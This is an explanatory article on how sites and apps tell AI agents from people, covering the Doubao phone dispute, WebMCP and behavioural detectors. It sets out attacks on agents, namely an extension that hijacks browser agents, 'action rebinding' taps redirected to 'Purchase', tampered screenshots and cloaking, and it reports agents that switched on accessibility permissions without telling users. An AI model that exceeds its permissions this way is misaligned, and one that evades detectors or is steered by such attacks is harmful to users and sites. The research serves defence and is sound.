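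Anthropic tested these defences with attacks collected from professional testers. Without the defences, attacks that reached the model succeeded 3.8% of the time against Claude Opus 5. With them, none succeeded against Opus 5, and 0.3% succeeded against Claude Fable 5. These are good results against instructions hidden in web pages, but a forged click submits the preset task as if the user had chosen it. When Claude opens the inbox to carry out that task, the action matches the apparent request. If the forged click still works, the classifier may approve an action that the old approval box would have left to the user.

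### Hijacking the agent inside the browser

Browsers with built-in agents have had a similar problem. The Hacker News' *One Extension Could Hijack AI Assistants Across Chrome, Comet, Edge, Opera Neon* (2026) reports that researchers at Forever Security used an ordinary extension to take control of AI features in four browsers and of Claude in Chrome.

In all five products, the model runs on the company's servers and decides what to do, while a component in the browser reads the screen and carries out the actions. That component accepts commands from only one website, which for Comet is perplexity.ai. The researchers' extension needed two common permissions, one to change web pages and one to change the browser's network traffic. It used them to insert its own code into the trusted website and send commands from there.

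In Comet, Edge, Opera Neon and Claude in Chrome, the extension could make the agent act for the attacker. In Comet it could also read any file on the computer. In Chrome it couldn't direct an agent, but it could read files and, according to Unit 42, switch on the camera and microphone without the user's consent. Google fixed the Chrome flaw in January 2026, and Microsoft fixed the one in Edge in July. The findings on Comet, Opera Neon and Claude in Chrome rest on Forever Security's own account. Nobody is known to have used any of these attacks outside a demonstration.

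Checking isTrusted in the shop's page would not help here, because the attacker forges the command to the agent, and the agent then clicks "Buy" as usual. A browser that makes trusted clicks for its agent would also make them when the command comes from an attacker.

Separating the agent's browser from the user's would limit the damage. Anthropic's *Claude Cowork gets a built-in browser* describes a browser inside Claude's desktop app that needs no extension and is separate from the user's own tabs and logins. As with a virtual machine, the user loses some convenience, because the agent can't order shoes from an account it isn't signed in to.

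### Why the shop can't tell who pressed "Buy"

Four different things could have caused the shop to receive a trusted click on "Buy":

1. The user pressed the mouse button.
2. The agent pressed it because the user had asked for the shoes.
3. The agent pressed it because a product review contained hidden instructions.
4. A hostile extension had taken control of the agent.

In all four cases, the order comes from the same browser and signed-in account. If the agent uses browser-level input, isTrusted is true each time and user activation should be present, but neither signal was meant to record who decided to click.

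Browser makers could set `isTrusted` to false for agents' clicks, but agents then couldn't use controls that require user activation, such as a button that opens a payment window. The browser would also have to recognise agents. Claude orders shoes with the same debugging commands that a developer's test uses to check the order form, and nothing in a mouse press identifies the program behind it as an AI model. The change also wouldn't affect agents that click through the operating system.

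Some sites try to detect agents from pointer movement, which at best gives a probability that an agent is in control. Alternatively, the agent or the browser can send the site a signal that identifies the agent.

### WebMCP and the agentInvoked field

WebMCP is a proposed web standard that lets a site offer its functions to AI agents as tools, so that an agent doesn't have to find the right button in a screenshot. PPC Land reports that Chrome 149 made it available as an origin trial, which websites can join to test an unfinished feature on real visitors. It was still on trial in late September, according to *宣告式 API* (Klepper and Beaufort, 2026), from the Chinese version of Google's documentation.

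A site can define a tool in JavaScript or by adding labels to an ordinary form. With a form, the process goes as follows:

1. The developer gives the form a tool name and a description of what it does.
2. The browser turns the form's fields into a list of values that an agent can supply.
3. When an agent calls the tool, the browser moves the focus to the form and fills in the fields, where the user can see them.
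4. The user presses "Submit". If the developer has added a setting named toolautosubmit, the form is instead submitted when the agent calls the tool.

The submit event has a field named agentInvoked. Google's *Declarative API* says this field is true "whenever a form is triggered by an AI agent", so that a site can adapt its behaviour. The site can therefore detect an agent's submission, which it couldn't do with isTrusted. The agent calls the form as a tool, so it doesn't need to click.

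Developers of Angular, a widely used toolkit for building web applications, tested WebMCP and reported two problems in *Early Feedback from the Angular Team*. WebMCP identified an agent only when the form was submitted, so a page couldn't react while the agent was still filling it in. It also didn't produce the events that normally signal that a field has changed. Angular depends on those events, so it ignored everything the agent had entered.

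The agentInvoked field also doesn't record who filled in what, as AI Engineer, a site that publishes talks for developers, points out in its notes on a WebMCP presentation. If the user chose the shoes and the agent mistakenly entered ten pairs, the shop couldn't tell from agentInvoked whose mistake it was.

A value of false does little to prove that a person submitted the form. If an agent ignores the tool and clicks "Submit" through the debugging protocol, WebMCP has no tool call to report, so the submission will presumably look like a person's. The server also relies on the page's script to pass the value on, and someone who controls the browser can change what the script sends.

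### Should agents declare themselves?

Disclosure would help sites that are willing to serve agents. A shop could show an agent's user a summary of the order before taking payment, or hold an unusually large order until the user confirmed it on their phone. If the user later disputed the purchase, the shop would have a record that an agent had placed it. Sites would also have less reason to study how every visitor moves the mouse. That kind of detection is intrusive and can mistake people who use voice control or other accessibility tools for bots.

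The main argument against disclosure is that sites can use it to block agents. A company might block them from its site because agents don't look at advertisements, or because it wants customers to use its own assistant. Agents that identify themselves would be blocked first, so users would notice them failing more often and switch to agents that don't identify themselves.

Automation tools already face this incentive with navigator.webdriver, which Playwright turns off for AI agents, according to DataDome. Unlike with that property, an agent has a practical reason to use the tool and be identified through agentInvoked, because a labelled form is easier to complete than a page it has to work out from a screenshot. That reason disappears if sites respond by refusing the order.

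Disclosing an agent's involvement can also expose the user. Someone who can't operate a mouse may rely on an agent for all their shopping, and a site that treats agents' orders differently will treat that person differently every time. They may also not want every shop to know that they use an agent. But a shop has a reasonable interest in knowing that software filled in an order for ten pairs of shoes. Declaring the agent's involvement in a single form submission is a fair compromise, because it tells the shop about that order without labelling everything else the user does in the browser.

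None of this protects a shop from an agent that hides, so the shop shouldn't accept a risky order merely because agentInvoked is false. For expensive purchases, a developer can leave out toolautosubmit, so that an agent using the tool fills in the form and the user checks it before pressing "Submit". But an agent that can send trusted clicks could also press that button. To confirm that a person took part, the shop has to ask for something the agent can't supply through the browser, such as a touch on a security key.

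## AI agents on phones, and recognising agents by behaviour

Few app developers can ask users to touch a security key before every tap, so developers who want to know whether a person or an AI agent is tapping have to rely on what the operating system reports about each touch, or on what the touches look like. The developers of several of China's largest apps faced this problem in December 2025, after a phone maker gave an AI assistant permission to inject touches into any app.

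### The Doubao phone

ZTE, a Chinese maker of phones and telecoms equipment, launched the Nubia M153 on 1 December. The phone came with Doubao Mobile Assistant, an AI agent from ByteDance, the owner of TikTok. It cost 3,499 yuan, about $495, and at first only developers and people in the industry could buy it. Users told the assistant what they wanted, and it moved between apps to place orders, track parcels or reply to messages.

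Lv, Li and Zheng, in *WeChat, Some Chinese Banking Apps Block Access to ByteDance's New AI Agent*, reported that ZTE gave ByteDance's assistant INJECT_EVENTS, a permission Android reserves for software signed with the phone maker's key. One technician told them the assistant was in effect part of the operating system. It didn't need an accessibility service or the cooperation of the apps it operated.

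On 3 December, users said that WeChat, Tencent's messaging and payment app, had logged them out when the assistant tried to use it. The logout message mentioned an "abnormality in the login environment". WeChat said it had taken no specific action and that users might have triggered its existing security measures. Agricultural Bank of China and China Construction Bank told users in their apps to turn the assistant off before continuing.

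By 6 December several Alibaba apps, including the shopping app Taobao, were refusing logins from the phone, according to Pandaily's *Doubao AI Phone Faces App Compatibility Issues Following Launch* (2025). Alibaba's payment service, Alipay, also blocked the phone. The game Honor of Kings could reportedly detect when an AI was in control, and players had to start the game themselves.

The Alibaba apps refused the login even when the user opened them by hand. There was no synthetic touch to detect, so the apps were probably recognising the phone or the software on it. Such a check locks out the owner as well as the agent.

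### Fraud, advertising and ByteDance's concessions

*China's Agentic AI Controversy* (Sacks, 2026) reports that the banks could not distinguish the agent's actions from the user's, which exposed them to fraud. Standard Android normally marks an injected touch with the device ID −1, but ZTE builds the phone's version of Android and could change this. Even with that ID, the banks could not have told the agent from Android banking malware, which also taps through software. If a bank accepts injected touches in case the customer is using Doubao, it gives up one sign that a thief is operating the phone.

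Defenders of the phone thought the apps were protecting their business. Sang Jitao, a professor at Beijing Jiaotong University, said Doubao had "taken a bite out of someone else's cake". Shopping and social apps make money when people look at advertisements and recommendations, and an agent that goes straight to the order page skips both. Zhou Jingping, chief security officer of the security company Knownsec, described the dispute as a struggle for private data among phone makers, AI developers and app companies.

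Both explanations are plausible, but their plausibility varies by app. A bank loses little advertising income to an agent, so security is the more likely reason for its warnings. Taobao also had a commercial reason, because ByteDance sells goods online through Douyin, its Chinese video app.

Doubao's team denied hacking other apps. It said users had to authorise the assistant before it could operate the phone, and that the assistant would not make payments or verify users' identities for them. ByteDance then restricted what the assistant could do in finance, rewards and gaming, according to Singapore Polytechnic's *Why ByteDance’s AI Phone Hit a Wall* (2025).

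These limits cover some of the riskiest taps, but they don't determine what the assistant may read. When a task needs planning, the phone sends images of the screen to ByteDance's servers. The company's team said it would not store the images there for training. In a widely shared video, a user found their bank balance visible on other devices where they had signed in to Doubao.

### Whose permission does the agent need?

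On the day of the launch, a Chinese standards body, the Cloud Computing Standards and Open Source Promotion Committee, published guidelines on how agents should interact with apps. Under the guidelines, an agent must not get around another app's verification by simulating the user. Lv and colleagues added that "dual authorization", presumably by both the user and the app, would take time to set up.

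Sacks describes two views of what the law should require. One is that an agent needs authorisation from each app, under criteria the companies negotiate. The other is that the user's instruction is enough, because the data belongs to the phone's owner. The second view is convincing for the owner's calendar or shopping history. It is weaker for a group chat, which contains other people's messages, and for a bank account if the bank has to cover fraud losses.

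Chinese regulators chose to watch the phone in use before deciding whether to intervene, according to Sacks's contacts in the industry. As of March 2026, no rule stopped other manufacturers from granting INJECT_EVENTS to an AI agent. Chen Tianhao of Tsinghua University had proposed standards, possibly mandatory, under which agents would recognise high-risk actions and hand control back to the user. An alliance of financial technology companies had published recommendations for agents in finance. Others proposed processing sensitive data such as chat logs on the device, or using competition law to stop Doubao from steering shoppers to ByteDance's shop.

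Meanwhile, ByteDance was discussing partnerships with other phone makers, including Lenovo and Vivo. The agent on Samsung's Galaxy S26 instead mainly uses interfaces that app developers have agreed to provide, though Samsung was developing screen reading and tapping as a fallback. Alipay had opened a portal through which agents could order food or use financial services. An app that offers such an interface can detect when an agent is calling it, much as a website can with WebMCP, and can set its own limits.

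Agents without either kind of access often use accessibility services instead. The Nanfang Compliance Technology Research Institute, a Chinese think tank, tested six phones with AI agents and found that the agents turned on accessibility permissions without notifying the user. The permission went off again after the task on some phones, but on others it was still on after the agent had ordered a taxi.

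### What a touch reveals

If an app gets no useful mark of where a touch came from, it can still measure how the touch was made. For *Turing Test on Screen* (2026), Zhu, Zheng and colleagues recorded people and agents using 21 apps, including social media, shopping and travel planning. The people included younger, middle-aged and elderly adults, and the agents included UI-TARS, AutoGLM and two versions of MobileAgent-E.

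The agents' swipes were almost perfectly straight, while people's swipes curved and wobbled. Human taps mostly lasted between 0.05 and 0.10 seconds because a finger takes time to press and lift, but the agents' taps had almost no duration. People usually moved on to the next action quickly and only sometimes waited, while UI-TARS typically took 5 to 10 seconds between actions and MobileAgent-E took 50 to 80.

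The researchers turned such differences into 24 measurements of speed, shape and timing, and used them to train two standard kinds of classifier. Both identified unmodified agents with nearly perfect accuracy. In social media apps, a much simpler rule based only on the length of each tap was right 99.8% of the time, and one based only on the pauses was right 88% of the time.

Phones can also use motion sensors to help distinguish real touches from injected ones. A finger pressing on the glass moves the phone slightly, and the accelerometer and gyroscope, which measure movement and rotation, detect this. An ordinary injected touch doesn't move the phone, so an app can check whether the phone moved when the screen reported a touch, as long as the sensor readings are genuine.

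Wang, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *ActReal*, found that detectors using both touch and motion data usually failed to recognise a system-level agent designed to pass as a person. They did not test banking and payment apps, which use this evidence as one part of a larger security system.

### Detectors for agents on the web

Websites have the same problem, but the evidence is somewhat different because most desktop visitors use a pointer and a keyboard. For *FP-Agent*, Wang, Shafiq and Vekaria (2026) built a test website where visitors booked a flight, shopped and wrote in a forum. They ran seven agents about 1,000 times each: OpenAI's Atlas and ChatGPT Agent, Claude for Chrome, Comet, Manus, Browser Use and Skyvern. They also recruited 56 students, who produced 546 sessions.

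A script on the site recorded 418 browser features, such as settings and screen size, and 50 behavioural features. The browser features were of limited use because several agents had the same ones. Behaviour separated the agents from people and from each other. Some agents pasted text in one step while others typed it, and some repeatedly deleted and retyped text. Some moved the pointer to a button without crossing the space between, or scrolled in sudden jumps.

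The researchers trained a classifier on these features and compared it with the bot detection of Cloudflare, which protects many websites. Their classifier detected all seven agents, while Cloudflare detected one. The researchers warn that they tested only a limited range of agents, tasks and computers, and that future agents may behave more like people.

A detector can appear to recognise agents when it has learned to recognise the laboratory's computers. In *Are Web Agents Still Detectable?*, Nilforushan, Sugiura and colleagues (2026) trained a different detector on the FP-Agent recordings. It scored a ROC-AUC of 0.980 when the training and test data came from separate groups of browsers, but only 0.618, not far above guessing, when they came from separate devices. This detector seems to have relied more on signs of the browser and its surroundings than on typing or scrolling, so the result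 doesn't overturn FP-Agent's findings about behaviour.

Ali, Karim and colleagues developed AgentShield in 2026. It collects evidence through web forms that change as the visitor uses them, measuring how much the pointer moves, how long each key stays down and how long the visitor takes to react to a field. According to Nilforushan and colleagues, AgentShield flagged all 139 runs by agents in their default form and none of 11 sessions by people.

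The first figure is strong evidence that ordinary agents are easy to detect this way. The second is much weaker, because six of AgentShield's own researchers produced all 11 sessions. Even if the sessions had been independent, a detector that wrongly flagged one human session in ten would flag none of the 11 about 31% of the time.

Such detectors may not recognise AI at all. In *What Does It Take to Detect an AI Agent?*, Choudhary, Schmidt and colleagues (2026) found that detectors respond to how automation tools generate events, not to how an agent reasons. An ordinary script that uses the same tool as an agent may therefore look like one.

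*Proof-of-Agentness* (2026) offers some evidence of this confusion. It compared twelve people with three agents and three rule-following bots on a test shopping site. One type of classifier mistook 47 of the bots' visits for agents' visits, and another mistook 46. Such errors matter to a shop that wants to serve customers' agents but keep out bots that buy up its stock.

Developers can also change how their agents click and type. Nilforushan and colleagues found that an agent built to resemble a person got past existing defences in most of their tests. Behavioural detection is therefore useful for measuring how much traffic comes from ordinary agents, which don't try to hide, but a shop can't rely on it to stop a determined fraudster.

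### People who look like agents

Some people also use computers in ways that a detector may mistake for an agent's. The table's second and third columns combine findings from the research on phones and websites. The last column lists people who could plausibly produce the same signal, though these studies did not measure how often that happens.

| Signal | Usual for a person | Common for an agent | Who else may produce it |
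|---|---|---|---|
| Length of a tap | 0.05 to 0.10 seconds | almost zero | someone whose voice-control program makes the tap |
| Shape of a swipe | curved and uneven | straight | someone whose accessibility tool makes the swipe |
| Pauses | mostly short | several seconds before each action | someone who speaks each command or needs time to read |
| Text entry | one key at a time | sometimes all at once | someone who uses dictation or a password manager |
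| Pointer path | continuous | sometimes a jump to the target | someone who navigates with a keyboard or screen reader |
| Movement of the phone | slight movement with each touch | none | someone whose phone is fixed to a wheelchair or desk |

A person who controls a phone by voice could match several rows. Their taps would be synthetic, their swipes straight and their pauses long, and the phone might be in a holder. Adding signals normally makes a detector more accurate, but here each added signal would make it more likely to mistake this person for an agent.

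People without disabilities can look like agents too. Akamai, a company that delivers and protects websites, found that the people its model wrongly flagged had often opened a page, clicked one link and left. Agents behave similarly, moving directly to a target and clicking it, often with gaps of two or three seconds between mouse events. Akamai called the mistakes "structurally reasonable" and expected better training to reduce them.

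A small error rate can still affect many people. Nilforushan and colleagues combined several methods into a detector that wrongly flagged 2.58% of 155 human sessions as agents. If a site had 100,000 visits, 1,000 of them by agents, a detector with that error rate would flag about 2,550 human visits. Even if it also caught every agent, more than two-thirds of the visits it flagged would be human.

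Those 155 sessions came from desktop computers. The researchers acknowledge that they did not measure false alarms on phones, or among people with privacy extensions or assistive tools. Until someone does, a company whose app logs users out on this evidence can't know how many disabled customers it is turning away. Asking for a fingerprint or a PIN instead would inconvenience a wrongly flagged person much less, though the app would have to offer a method that the person can use.

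### What happens to agents that identify themselves

An agent can identify itself to a website through Web Bot Auth, an emerging method in which it cryptographically signs part of each request. The signature makes the agent's identity hard to forge. But an agent can leave the signature out, and a website may deny access to an agent that identifies itself.

*Agent-Targeted Cloaking on the Web* (2026) used fifteen declared identities to measure how sites treat agents that say they are AI. About one site in five refused an agent that declared itself as AI. Most of these refusals were not mentioned in any policy the site had published, and they disappeared when the agent claimed to be an ordinary browser. On most of the affected pages, the refusal changed what the agent told its user.

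These refusals support the main argument against disclosure, which is that it gives agents a reason to hide.

A signature doesn't show whether an agent is behaving properly either. Google Cloud says it is building risk models that combine an agent's identity with its live actions, because an attacker may have taken over an agent with a valid identity. The models also consider the reputation of the signed-in account and how behaviour changes over time. Behaviour can then help a site decide whether to trust an order without first proving that a person placed it.

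### When the screen changes before the tap

Hostile apps can recognise agents too. An app can study the touches on its own screen without special permission, so it can wait until an agent seems to be in control and the owner may not be watching. It can then exploit the agent's long pauses.

When an agent taps, it relies on a screenshot that is several seconds old and acts as if nothing has changed since. *Mind the Gap* (Qian, Qian and colleagues, 2026) gives an innocent example in which a call comes in just as an agent is about to send a message, and the agent's tap answers the call.

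In "action rebinding", an app deliberately changes what is on the screen after an agent has looked at it but before the agent taps. Suppose a user asks an agent to write something down in a notes app. The agent looks at the screen and chooses the button for a new note. Before it taps, the notes app brings a shopping app to the front, which Android allows any app to do, and the tap lands on "Purchase".

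This differs from prompt injection because the hostile app doesn't plant any instructions. The agent chooses a sensible action for the screen it read, but that screen is gone by the time it taps. Android's permission system doesn't block the tap, because the agent is authorised and the button is visible.

Qian and colleagues tested six open-source agents: Mobile-Agent-v3, Droidrun, mobile-use, AppAgent, mobiagent and AutoGLM. The average time between looking at the screen and tapping it ranged from 4.18 to 15.43 seconds, depending on the agent and the task. Redirecting a single tap worked every time. The researchers also tried 15 complete tasks, such as sending a text message, installing an app and buying something online. Every agent carried out at least ten of them for the hostile app, and two carried out all 15.

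A hostile app could also make each of the six agents grant access to the photo album by redirecting a single tap. Unlike malware such as Cerberus, the app doesn't need an accessibility service for this, because the agent can already tap.

Confirmation dialogs helped only partly. The agents refused a dialog asking to delete files in 59 of 60 trials when it appeared without any context. They accepted it in 34 of 60 when the hostile app had first given them a plausible reason to expect it, including all ten trials with AutoGLM.

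These were open-source agents, and the researchers chose target apps that suited the attack. The user also had to ask the agent to use the hostile app. The results don't establish how often the attack would succeed against a commercial assistant such as Doubao. But any agent that reads the screen, processes it for several seconds and then taps a fixed position has the same basic weakness.

The three-second delay that Firefox put on dialog buttons after Ruderman's 2004 attack would do little to protect these agents. An agent that took its screenshot ten seconds ago won't notice a dialog that has appeared since, and the button may be active by the time the agent's tap arrives. Qian and colleagues found that making an agent reason longer as a safety measure gives the attacker more time.

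### Checking the screen again

Qian and colleagues call for defences that preserve "context integrity", meaning that the agent acts in the same situation it observed, but they don't propose a specific design. *Temporal UI State Inconsistency in Desktop GUI Agents* (2026) proposes one for desktop computers. Just before each click, a program around the agent takes a new screenshot, compares it with the old one, and cancels the click if the screen has changed in a suspicious way. Developers can add this check without retraining the model.

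Deciding which changes are suspicious is hard. Comparing the whole screen catches a large new window, but a clock or progress bar can cause a false alarm. Comparing only the area around the target avoids most false alarms but misses changes elsewhere. Checking the list of open windows reveals new ones, but not one that was already open and hidden. Combining these methods should therefore work better than using any one alone.

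The proposal limits the check to half a second, whereas the gap between the agent's first screenshot and its click is more than three seconds. This gives an attacker much less time, but the screen could still change after the second screenshot.

A more complete fix would attach the intended app to the tap, so that Android could discard the tap if another app had come to the front. Agents currently can't do this when they tap a position on the screen. They could ask the system to press a particular button instead, but they often use positions because many apps don't label their buttons consistently.

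Android's protection for sensitive buttons could block a redirected tap on "Purchase" if the agent uses an ordinary accessibility service, but not if the agent has the INJECT_EVENTS permission, as Doubao does.

Rechecking the screen also assumes that the screenshot is genuine and shows what a person would see. In *(A)I Sees What You Don't*, Zhang, Xie and colleagues (2026) tested seven attacks by a hostile app on five agents that control a phone from a computer through Android's debugging connection. Every agent was vulnerable to at least six. Some attacks gave the model information that people couldn't see on the screen, and others interfered with the connection between the phone and the computer. They recommend filtering screenshots before the model receives them, storing screenshots where other apps can't alter them, monitoring app activity and authenticating commands between the two devices.

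Hostile websites can also recognise an agent and show it a different page from the one a person would get, as *A Whole New World* (2025) describes. Agents are easier to single out than people because many of them have nearly identical browsers. Showing agents different pages seems uncommon so far, since *Agent-Targeted Cloaking on the Web* found that sites rarely served content written only for agents.

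Honest sites might also use the gap between an agent's reading of the screen and its tap to recognise agents. Nilforushan and colleagues suggest that a site could make small changes to a page during an action and see whether the visitor responds to them. They add that the test would have to rarely mistake people with slow connections or assistive tools for agents. An agent that rechecked the screen before every click to protect itself from hostile apps would be harder to detect this way.
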